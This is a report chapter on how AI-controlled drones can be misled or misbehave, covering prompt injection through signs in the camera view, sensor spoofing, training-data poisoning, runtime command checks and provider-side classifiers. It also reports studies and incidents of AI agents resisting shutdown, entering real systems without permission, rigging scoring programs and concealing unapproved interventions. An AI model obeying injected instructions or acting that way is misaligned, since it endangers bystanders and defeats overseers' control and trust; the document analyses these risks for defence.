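An outsider can sometimes redirect an AI-controlled drone by putting something misleading in front of its camera, because the AI acts on what it sees and reads. Unlike the intrusions in the previous section, this does not require a password, a software flaw or a transmitter. Signed updates and authenticated links do not prevent it, since the misleading material arrives through the drone's own camera, which is working normally.

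A runtime check on the model's commands can work even when nobody has noticed the deception, but only if the resulting command breaks a rule.

### Three ways to mislead the AI

Attackers can mislead the software by manipulating its sensor inputs, for example with false satellite signals or a printed pattern that makes image software misjudge a person's distance. This also works against drones that have no language model.

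Prompt injection means placing instructions where a language model will read them, such as on a sign or a web page. The model reads the instructions correctly but wrongly follows them, because it receives them along with the operator's request and has no dependable way to tell who wrote which part. The instructions can come from far away. Ramos Silva and Burke warn that a reply from an online map service could contain them.

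Models learn from examples, so someone who can alter a model's training data can teach it a lasting mistake before the drone takes off. Park and colleagues retrained their small model on synthetic examples of drone actions. If an outsider had tampered with those examples, the model might have learned to misjudge one kind of obstacle while flying well in ordinary tests. The owner would then have to find the bad examples and retrain the model, or replace it, whereas a misleading sign can be taken down. The experiments described below all test attacks on finished models, so they do not show how easily corrupted data could affect a drone.

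### A false sign on a roof

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading signs could change the decisions of two models that interpret both images and words, GPT-4o and the small open-weight InternVL2.5. In three separate tasks, the models had to choose a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, pick out a particular police car from the air, and stop a real ground robot for an obstacle. The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice the attacker wanted.

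| Task | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof (images) | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% |
| | InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Find the right car (images) | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% |
| | InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Stop for an obstacle (real robot, sign on the obstacle) | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |

The team also ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92 per cent of runs, even though the camera's angle and the light kept changing.

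Better image recognition would not have prevented all of these errors. In the robot test, GPT-4o identified that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

These rates are probably higher than a casual attacker would achieve, because the team refined its signs and knew the model's task, and some plainer signs failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody has repeated the test on the newest models. The drones flew only in simulation. Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but did not test any.

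Manipulated sensor inputs have misled real drones. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that automatically follow a person at a set distance. A printed pattern made the drones misjudge the distance and come close enough to be caught or to crash. This worked every time on a drone the team had built, whose tracking software they knew completely. It also worked on three commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir, whose software the team had not seen.

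Xie and colleagues note that police and stalkers both use this kind of tracking. A suspect could exploit the flaw to bring down a police drone, and a stalking victim could exploit it to capture the stalker's drone and help identify the pilot. If manufacturers fix the flaw, they will protect stalkers as well as police.

### Why a drone cannot ignore every sign

Making the model disregard all text in the camera image would be a simple but risky defence against prompt injection, because some signs are genuine warnings. A drone that ignores a notice about a closed landing site could hurt someone.

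*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in seven models, using 250 cases in which an AI edits photographs and 100 in which it plans a household robot's actions. Its most detailed comparison of defences used photo editing with GPT-4o, where the genuine warnings were copyright notices and requests not to change the picture. The table gives averages over seven ways of presenting the text.

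| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed genuine warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 50.4% |
| Filter that removes all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Separate steps for reading, judging and planning | 2.2% | 93.3% |

The filter blocked every attack, but also every genuine warning. The third defence calls the model three times. The first call lists any text or symbols in the picture, the second classifies them as a genuine warning or an attempt to redirect the task, and the third makes the plan.

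A low attack rate can therefore be misleading on its own. In a comparison across models, GPT-5 without a defence never followed misleading text, but it followed only about 4 per cent of genuine warnings. It mostly ignored writing in the picture. With the three-step defence, it followed 97 per cent of the warnings and still none of the misleading text.

Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on a drone landing task, using an image of a roof with people on it and a sign falsely labelling it safe. The unprotected model chose that roof. With the defence, the model compared the sign with the people in the image and chose a different roof. This single example does not establish a success rate for drones.

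The extra calls also take time. Park and colleagues measured 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per action for large commercial models, so three calls would take roughly 4 to 11 seconds. A drone can hover that long before landing, but a drone following a moving car would lose it.

An attacker may also try to deceive the judging model. When Chang and colleagues altered images using complete knowledge of an open-weight model, the defended system still followed the misleading goal in 34 to 56 per cent of cases. The altered images rarely worked on other models. Chang and colleagues consider this attack less practical against robots than against photo-editing software, but open-weight models have the disadvantage that anyone can study them in this way.

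A misleading sign seen by one drone might also affect others in its group. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this with robots in a simulated kitchen, running each attack five times. When a single request to GPT-4o-mini contained every robot's observations and the model replied with an action for each, misleading text in one robot's observations could change what the others did. Giving each robot its own request reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Park and colleagues' drones also performed better when separate copies of a model flew them, so dividing the work may improve both performance and security.

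### How a runtime check works

A runtime check does not try to work out whether someone has misled the model. It looks only at the command:

1. The model proposes a command, such as flying to a point at a certain height and speed.
2. An independent component compares the command with fixed limits on place, height, speed and permission.
3. It passes the command to the autopilot, changes it to fit the limits, or refuses it.
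4. It records the command and the decision.

In Ramos Silva and Burke's server, this component first confirms who is sending the command and what they are allowed to do. It then checks how often commands are arriving, whether the height and speed are acceptable, and whether the destination is inside the boundary. If it refuses a command, it returns the broken rule and a suggested fix so the model can propose a better one. If the check itself fails, the server blocks the command.

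Suppose a surveyor is photographing a field next to a school. The drone may fly up to 40 metres high and at up to 8 metres a second. It may not enter the playground, which lies between 120 and 160 metres east of the takeoff point. The drone is hovering 80 metres east of the takeoff point, directly in line with the playground. The surveyor can change the boundary, but the model can't.

| Proposed command | What the check finds | Decision |
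|---|---|---|
| Fly to 100 metres east at 5 metres a second | Within every limit | Pass |
| Climb to 60 metres | 20 metres too high | Change to 40 metres, or refuse |
| Fly to 140 metres east | The destination is in the playground | Refuse |
| Fly straight to 180 metres east | The destination is allowed, but the route crosses the playground | Refuse |
| Delete the playground boundary | The model lacks permission | Refuse |

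The same rule stops the drone from entering the playground whether the model was responding to a false sign, a mistaken map or a request from the surveyor.

The check has to cover the whole route, because checking only the destination of the fourth command would let the drone fly over the children. The boundary also needs a margin, because a drone cannot stop instantly. If this one can slow down by 4 metres a second every second, it needs 8² ÷ (2 × 4), or 8 metres, to stop from its full speed of 8 metres a second. The check should therefore trigger braking at least 8 metres before the playground, and further away if the drone's position is uncertain.

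Designers disagree about when to change a command and when to refuse it. The system in *PEACE* (2026) raises or lowers out-of-range heights, but it refuses commands to cross a boundary and reports the failure to the AI planner. Ramos Silva and Burke's server refuses unacceptable heights too. Changing the height keeps the job going but can be dangerous. If the model sets a height of 60 metres to clear a 50-metre mast and the system lowers it to 40, the drone could hit the mast.

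### How well the checks worked

Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its permitted area. Each model received the order five times with each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. In 48 trials the model declined, so the server had no command to check. In the other 62 the model sent the command and the server blocked it, so the drone never left the permitted area.

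The result is strong evidence that the boundary works against an obvious violation, but it is weaker evidence for subtle ones, because all 62 blocked flights came from the same order. On real drones, the team set the boundary just inside a netted outdoor cage, and the server blocked commands to fly beyond it.

Another test gave the models a message that claimed special authority and ordered them to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight records. The server blocked every attempt to climb that high. The motors were harder to protect because an operator sometimes has a good reason to cut them, so the server required confirmation instead of forbidding the command.

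A model that had accepted the false message could still confirm the command. xAI's Grok 4.20 cut the simulated drone's motors in all ten trials with its reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning switched on. Ramos Silva and Burke concluded that confirmation can catch accidental commands but cannot contain a model that keeps trying. They suggest sending the second confirmation through a separate channel that the model doesn't control. This could be a message to the surveyor's phone, for example.

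The team also ran 29 tests in which a hostile or confused client sent commands to the server. The server responded as intended in all of them, which included allowing four legitimate commands. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote both the server and the tests, and they acknowledge that the result covers only attacks they had thought of.

### False refusals, silent failures and delay

A check can also refuse a harmless command. In one simulated mission, a model flew a drone to a hospital and set up a new boundary around it. The way home was outside the boundary, so the check refused every command to return. A real drone's battery would keep draining while the model looked for an acceptable command.

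For this reason, a check should leave the drone a safe way to end the flight. When Ramos Silva and Burke's server has no recent information about the drone, it refuses takeoffs and new journeys but still allows the drone to hover, land or return.

Other faults stop a check from acting at all. The server had a rule to send the drone home when the battery fell to 25 per cent, which the code expressed as 0.25. But one autopilot reported a 77 per cent charge as 77. Even a 1 per cent charge would have been reported as 1, which is above 0.25, so a direct comparison would not have triggered the rule. The team found the mismatch and corrected for it. A flight with a full battery would not have revealed the problem, so owners need to test each check under conditions that should make it refuse a command or intervene.

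Simple checks cause almost no delay. The median delay across 80,551 calls to the server was 0.12 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 8 metres a second moves about a millimetre. Checks that use another AI model can be much slower. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for models that screen requests and replies. During the longest of these delays, the same drone would travel more than 11 metres. Those figures do not come from drone tests, but they suggest using fixed rules for urgent decisions and slower models before takeoff or while the drone hovers.

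### Purpose and ownership

Fixed limits cannot stop a harmful command that stays inside them. If the surveyor's boundary includes a roof with people on it, and a false sign causes the model to command a landing there, the command breaks no rule about place, height or speed. Stopping it would require another source of information, such as separate image software that detects people in the landing area.

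Fixed limits also cannot distinguish rescue from stalking, since a drone may receive the same order in either case, to stay ten metres behind a person at walking speed. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their server cannot guarantee what the commander intends. A permission system can confirm that a user is allowed to follow people, but it cannot determine the user's reason for doing so. An owner could ban flights close to houses, which would hinder a stalker but would also keep a rescue team's drone away from a collapsed house.

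Whether a runtime check prevents misuse also depends on who controls it. The surveyor wants the playground boundary to work, and so has good reason to keep the model and outsiders from changing it. A stalker who owns his drone can raise the limits, remove the check or never install one, and he can delete the record of his flights. A manufacturer could build in limits that are hard for a buyer to change, but these would not constrain someone who assembles a drone and installs open-source software.

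## Misaligned AI as the source of harm

When a drone's AI is misaligned, the danger comes from the model the owner has put in charge of the flight. The owner wants the runtime check to work, unlike a stalker, who can remove it from his own drone. Misalignment is easy to confuse with an error or with misuse.

### Three explanations for the same flight

If a survey drone flew low over a playground full of children, a witness would see the same flight whether the cause was a cyberattack, a hostile operator or a misaligned AI.

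| Explanation | What happened | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI made an error | Its map left out the playground | A correct map |
| The AI obeyed a harmful person | The operator told it to frighten the children | A model that refuses such orders |
| The AI pursued an unintended aim | It removed a boundary it knew about, to finish the survey | A boundary the model cannot change |

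Misaligned AI is the source of harm only when the AI pursues an unintended aim. A hostile operator and an error are enough to explain the civilian deaths caused by an AI-guided Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, so that case is not an example.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In one of its simulations, a company founder wants help keeping investors from finding out about a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead them and altered the record of the payment. In another, it helped him at first, then passed information from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Because the same model can either obey a harmful user or act against him, investigators have to judge each incident separately.

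Lynch and colleagues look at what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, and how it behaved in similar runs. They also read its written reasoning, but cautiously, because that may not reflect what drove the model's decision.

### Four conditions

A misaligned AI can hurt someone with a drone only if four conditions hold together:

- It pursues an unintended aim, and causing or risking harm helps it achieve that aim.
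- It has access to a drone, because someone granted it access or because it bought or took one.
- It has enough skill to use the drone for that aim.
- Oversight fails to stop it in time.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses similar categories. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence into means, motive and opportunity to examine whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. This conclusion is about software on company computers, so it is relevant to an AI's aim but shows little about its access to aircraft.

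The conditions are much easier to meet in the playground case than in one where an AI acquires drones by itself to attack people. The evidence for the two cases also differs.

### Do models pursue unintended aims?

In laboratory tests, some AI models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, sometimes despite instructions to allow it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report such tests in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, as does Palisade Research in its *Technical Report* on a robot dog.

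Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, may explain the results of an earlier test of this kind. The models had to solve maths problems but were also told of a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to comply with the shutdown, it did so immediately in 84 per cent of runs. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and again in all 1,000 when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Two OpenAI models also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

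If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have revealed it. Google DeepMind therefore sees the behaviour as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions rather than evidence that a model has its own goals, though it does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Gemini's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, so it may not have believed the threat.

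Unclear instructions probably do not explain every result. Palisade Research, which had reported the original behaviour, found that its own clearer instructions reduced the resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its setup and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones Google DeepMind had written. This sensitivity to wording is also a problem for drone operators. The surveyor can state that the boundary matters more than finishing before dark, but cannot anticipate every conflict between the task and someone's safety.

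One reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that the researchers had missed the point, because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task. The reader said that a capable model will tend to work this out, and that an explicit instruction not to resist may merely outweigh that reasoning. The same would apply to many other harmful shortcuts, and in the reader's view nobody can forbid them all. One of the researchers replied that the tests show only that a model may resist a shutdown that blocks its current task, not that it has a general tendency to preserve itself.

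The disagreement makes little difference in the playground case, because a model whose only goal is to finish one survey already has a reason to remove the boundary. A general tendency would matter more for a model that might resist its owner's control for a long time across many jobs.

Tests in simulated workplaces provide some evidence that AI models can act on their own objections. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a research agent disagrees with an experiment its managers approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Most of the other models also intervened in some runs, but almost always told the team. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these rates do not show how common it is in ordinary use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test.

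Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case in which an agent harmed a person to further its aim. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected the agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### What the 2026 incidents reveal about motive

During security tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' real computer systems without permission, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

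OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating as a main cause of its incident. The agents had to solve difficult exercises, some of which may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up. The 198 exercises (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents continued even after they had the correct answer because they wrongly expected the scoring program to require more, but the extra work did not improve their scores.

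METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents had worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating. This supports OpenAI's account of the motive.

OpenAI also found behavior that cheating on the assigned exercise does not explain. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Agents also adopted goals from one another that no one had assigned, although these goals grew out of the original tasks.

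*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic has since changed its view. After the July report, researchers re-ran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

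Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Drone investigators could make the same mistake if they accepted a model's statement that it thought the playground was empty.

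Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further incidents as serious as the four it had identified. This suggests such incidents are rare, but in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to do similar harm, so they are not a basis for calculating a risk for drones.

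Both companies have an interest in describing these events as excessive persistence rather than hostility. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Earlier outside scrutiny was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing.

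On this evidence, models sometimes pursue a task at other people's expense, which is the aim in the playground case. Neither company reports a model that set out to injure anyone.

### Access and skill

The surveyor connects the model to a drone, so the model doesn't have to acquire one. People can already give models this kind of access, since Ramos Silva and Burke's server lets a language model fly a real aircraft. The functions the owner includes determine what the model can do with the aircraft.

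Buying a drone is harder. An agent could probably place the order, since Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a shop in an office. But someone would have to accept the delivery, charge the battery and put the drone where it could take off. An agent might pay a person to do this or deceive them into it, but any helper could become suspicious.

An agent could also gain access to drones by breaking into a fleet server. AI models have become much better at cyberattacks, and the 2026 incidents show that agents can get into real companies' systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that an agent reached a drone. A fleet server would be especially valuable to such an agent because the company's staff will already have charged and positioned the drones.

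The skill a model needs depends on the harm. With a real drone, Claude Fable 5 could follow a person well but could not find its way between rooms. Flying to a chosen point outdoors takes much less skill because the autopilot does most of the flying. A model that can fly a drone to the last corner of a church roof can also fly one to a playground.

### Would anyone stop it in time?

The 2026 incidents raise doubts about oversight. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unapproved activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The agents continued until a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, but the company missed it in its first search and did not find it until August.

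Oversight of a drone has to work much faster, since a flight may last half an hour and a collision takes a second. But the operator has advantages that OpenAI's staff lacked. A drone is visible, it usually has one assigned task, and a person with a remote control can take over.

The cost pressure that Anthropic's Project Pilot report predicts could erode the protection that human involvement provides. Operators have a clear reason to keep a person involved while a model is unreliable, because the person prevents expensive mistakes, but that reason weakens as the model becomes more reliable. Anthropic therefore argues that operators should decide deliberately how much human involvement each use needs, and should not base that decision on efficiency alone where safety or privacy is at stake.

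The pressure to dismiss supervisors could become strong as software improves. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 flights a year, pays $30 per flight for supervision and loses $2,000 per crash. If the software would crash on 5 per cent of flights without supervision, preventing all 50 crashes saves $100,000, and supervision costs $30,000. If better software would crash on only 0.5 per cent, preventing all five crashes saves $10,000, but supervision still costs $30,000. A company that looked only at these figures would then dismiss its supervisors.

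The calculation leaves out injuries to people on the ground, unless the company has to pay for them. It also treats crashes as the only danger. A long record of safe flights is weak evidence about misalignment, because the problem appears only when the task conflicts with a limit. If a drone completes 999 surveys without reaching a boundary, those flights do not show what the model will do when a boundary blocks the next survey.

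### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known story about a misaligned drone comes from a 2023 talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, as described by PolitiFact, a simulated drone had orders to destroy missile sites, but only with a human operator's final permission. Training had taught the AI to prefer destroying the missiles, so it attacked the operator who refused permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

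The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the talk in the UK, presented the story as a real test in its published summary, writing that "one simulated test saw" the drone attack its operator (quoted in Willison, 2023). Social media posts and some news outlets spread the claim.

On 2 June 2023 the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a spokesperson denying that the Air Force had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force had conducted, but found no evidence that the event had happened as described.

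The story came from a single talk, but it seemed well supported because so many people repeated it. A cautious reader could have asked which software flew the drone, how many times the test ran and who else had seen the results.

Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. A thought experiment can show that a badly chosen reward leaves room for a harmful solution. The communication tower illustrates how forbidding one harmful shortcut may leave another open, the same problem that the reader of Google DeepMind's post raised. But a thought experiment cannot show whether a real system would find that solution, or how often. Stratton and Kehrt, in a later retelling, rightly note that Hamilton's correction did not rule out such an event, but the story is not evidence that one has occurred.

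There appears to be no documented case of a misaligned AI harming someone with a real drone. The closest physical example is probably a staged laboratory demonstration by Palisade Research, in which the model controlling a robot dog interfered with the shutdown in three of ten trials with the real robot. The lack of drone cases is only mildly reassuring, because language models still direct few drones, and a person is usually watching when they do.

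### How much physical dependence protects people

Some people who work on these systems worry more about misaligned AI than about hostile operators. In an online discussion of Drone-Bench, a participant apparently from Andon Labs was more concerned about loss of control than misuse, and therefore thought it mattered less whether Chinese or American models were more capable. One of the independent investigators of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

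The main reason to consider this pathway remote is that drones depend on people. OpenAI's agents could work for days because the computers kept running, whereas a small drone needs a fresh battery after less than an hour. Someone also has to repair it and carry it to the next site. Even in Project Pilot, people supplied the aircraft and chose the task. An AI that tried to run a long campaign against people's wishes would soon need their help, which they could refuse to give.

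This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI acting alone could sustain a long campaign. It applies much less to the playground flight, because the surveyor has already charged the battery and carried the drone to the site before the model does anything wrong. A fleet is an intermediate case. An AI that gained control of forty charged drones could launch them all without anyone's help, but they would have to land within the hour, and the staff could then leave them switched off.

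## Safeguards in AI models and services

A hostile operator cannot remove safeguards that run on an AI company's servers, as he could a runtime check on his own drone. If he asks a closed model to write his tracking software, up to six layers of protection may apply to the request, each using different information.

| Layer | Information it uses | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Location, contact and payment details | People with false identities or a reseller's account |
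| Trained refusals | The current conversation | A purpose the user hides |
| Misuse classifiers | The text of requests and answers | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Review across sessions | Activity over weeks and across linked accounts | Work that left no record or happened elsewhere |
| Account bans | Accounts linked to a known offender | New accounts, and software already delivered |
| Warnings to others | Findings from an investigation | Models that people run privately |

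### Access rules

AI companies set written rules for who may use their models and for what. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude to design or develop weapons, and a separate policy limits the countries where people may use it. These rules give the company grounds to close an account, but they only stop people who obey them or get caught.

The Russia-based team that worked on the drone swarm got past the country limits by disguising its location. Resellers make it even harder to identify users. Anthropic found that one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

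Some people don't know which company's model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says the requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The accusation calls for some caution because the two companies are competitors and the evidence is in Anthropic's private records. If it is correct, Anthropic was applying its access rules to Moonshot's false accounts and not to the people who wrote the requests.

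### Trained refusals in 2024

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested how well this worked for drones. It divided physical harm into four classes: harm to people, damage to property, attacks on infrastructure such as power lines, and violations of US aviation rules.

The benchmark had more than 400 instructions. Some asked for deliberate harm, some contained a danger the user might not have noticed, and some would break aviation rules. The rest were ordinary flying tasks, which measured how useful the models were. Seven models replied with drone code or a refusal. Two AI judges assessed the replies, and a simulator ran the code to see whether the drone hit anything.

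Tang and colleagues found that the models that wrote the best drone code tended to be the most dangerous. The table compares GPT-3.5-turbo, which completed 94 per cent of the ordinary tasks, with a small version of Meta's Code Llama.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately to the instruction | 98.9% | 64.4% |
| Recognised or avoided danger | 12.5% | 54.7% |
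| Caused no collision | 13.7% | 99.1% |

Part of this trade-off probably comes from the scoring, which counted a reply as collision-free if the drone hit nothing, even if the code didn't work. Code Llama almost never caused a collision, but it recognised or avoided danger in only 55 per cent of cases. Many of its other flights were probably harmless because it had misunderstood the instruction or written faulty code.

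Two further results suggest that a useful model does not have to be dangerous. A larger version of Code Llama understood more instructions than the small one and scored higher for handling danger, at 80 per cent. When Tang and colleagues included examples of safe behaviour with each request, GPT-3.5-turbo's score for handling danger rose from 12.5 to 87.2 per cent.

Models had more trouble with dangers that the user had not noticed. The largest Code Llama responded safely to more than 85 per cent of the deliberate attacks but to only about 42 per cent of the unintentionally dangerous requests, no better than the medium-sized version. An order to fly above a car and land, for example, contains no hostile words, so the model has to work out that the drone might land on the car.

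### Newer models and physical danger

The models in that benchmark are now several generations old. Newer studies use different tasks, so their scores do not show exactly how much models have improved.

*UAVBench* (2025) asked models to reason about drone flights. GPT-5 Chat scored about 80 per cent on a group of questions about rules, ethics and security. The strongest models answered 95 to 98 per cent of the security questions correctly but did about 20 percentage points worse on rules and ethics. A model that answers correctly may still not act on its answer during a flight. In Ramos Silva and Burke's boundary test, models declined fewer than half of the orders to leave the permitted area.

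In tests with robot arms, AI models refused unsafe requests less often when they controlled the robot than when they answered in writing. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of requests for written instructions, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. When six of the models directed the movement of a real robot's grippers, they refused 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

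Some models failed to recognise the object, and others named it correctly but did not work out what would happen. In 174 runs where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models described these dangers when asked in writing.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), by contrast, found no measurable change in the rate of unsafe actions by three closed models when they went from chat to controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of its eleven tasks paired a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the robot had to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space was a child's toy box. Across all six models tested, unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent with the arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to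 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90.

Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement. Differences between the tasks may matter more. Alt always included information that revealed the danger, such as a label or a laboratory record, whereas Sun and colleagues' models often had to infer the danger from the object. But when Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were, it did not help. They used only five tasks, each with one wording, so different tasks or wordings could change their average considerably.

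Alt also counted an answer as a refusal if the AI company's own filter blocked it. Some of the closed models' good results may therefore come from these filters, which a downloaded model does not have.

In 73 per cent of the unsafe runs in *SayDo*, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. Models also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as when they were chatting. The safest models, however, sometimes declined harmless tasks.

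*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models' decisions about hazards in 844 visual scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the existing models compared, but its decisions were completely correct in only 56 per cent of single-moment tasks and 62 per cent of longer ones.

None of these robot studies involved a drone, and a drone's controls might produce different results. The studies still give good reason not to treat a model's refusal in chat as proof that it would refuse in flight. In the opinion article *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that robots rejected openly malicious commands but became much less cautious when his team presented them differently. He argues for protections that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as zones around people that a robot cannot enter. A drone's runtime check can enforce a similar limit.

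### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers for prohibited uses. It can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give. A company can also update the classifier without retraining the main model.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. It had introduced them after finding people using Claude to work on weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers will be imperfect because much of the engineering involved is dual-use, but argues that an imperfect safeguard it can improve is better than none.

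Experience with older biology classifiers suggests that a classifier can reduce the quality of the help someone gets even if it doesn't make them give up. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on a dangerous bird flu virus. The classifiers on stronger models would have blocked this work, so the researcher did all of it on weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the researcher mostly received clerical help.

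In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins for largely medical purposes, and the classifiers let most of the work through. The classifiers were designed to keep beginners away from known biological weapons, but this was new research that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because a user's intent cannot be reliably inferred from the text.

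Harmful requests for drone software can be hard to recognize, because flight control and image recognition are ordinary engineering and a request for either may contain no sign of a weapon. A weapons classifier is also not designed to catch a stalker, who may need only a camera drone and software that makes it follow a person.

### Why a request for tracking code reveals little

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask a model for software that keeps one person in view of a drone's camera. Ten of them are stalkers, and the rest want to film themselves skiing, search for missing hikers or finish a robotics course.

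If 10,000 people send the same request and ten of them are stalkers, the chance that any one sender is a stalker is 1 in 1,000. Reading the request more carefully doesn't change this, because the harmless users wrote the same words. The company can either refuse all 10,000 people or help them all, including the ten stalkers.

Now suppose that some users give more information about their plans, and a classifier uses this information to flag eight of the ten stalkers, missing two. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other users, or about 200 people. Only 8 of the 208 flagged users, or just under 4 per cent, are stalkers.

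How the company responds to flags therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. Asking all 208 flagged users for more information would only slightly inconvenience most of them. Banning them all would punish 25 innocent users for every stalker, and reporting them all to the police would harm those innocent users even more.

More context can make a harmful request easier to recognize. A request to follow a named woman from her home without her noticing is much stronger evidence of harmful intent than a request to keep a skier in the picture. A careful stalker will leave such details out, so refusals and classifiers work best against people who reveal what they intend to do.

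### Review across sessions

A user who hides their purpose in one conversation may still reveal it over several weeks. The weapons developers that Anthropic investigated split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were building. An investigator who reads the sessions together can see that a camera program, a control program and a set of test results belong to the same weapon.

A procurement manager in Moscow was hard to identify for a similar reason. He used Claude to look up suppliers, request prices and prepare documents for buying goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane by itself. The overall pattern raised concern, and it included briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

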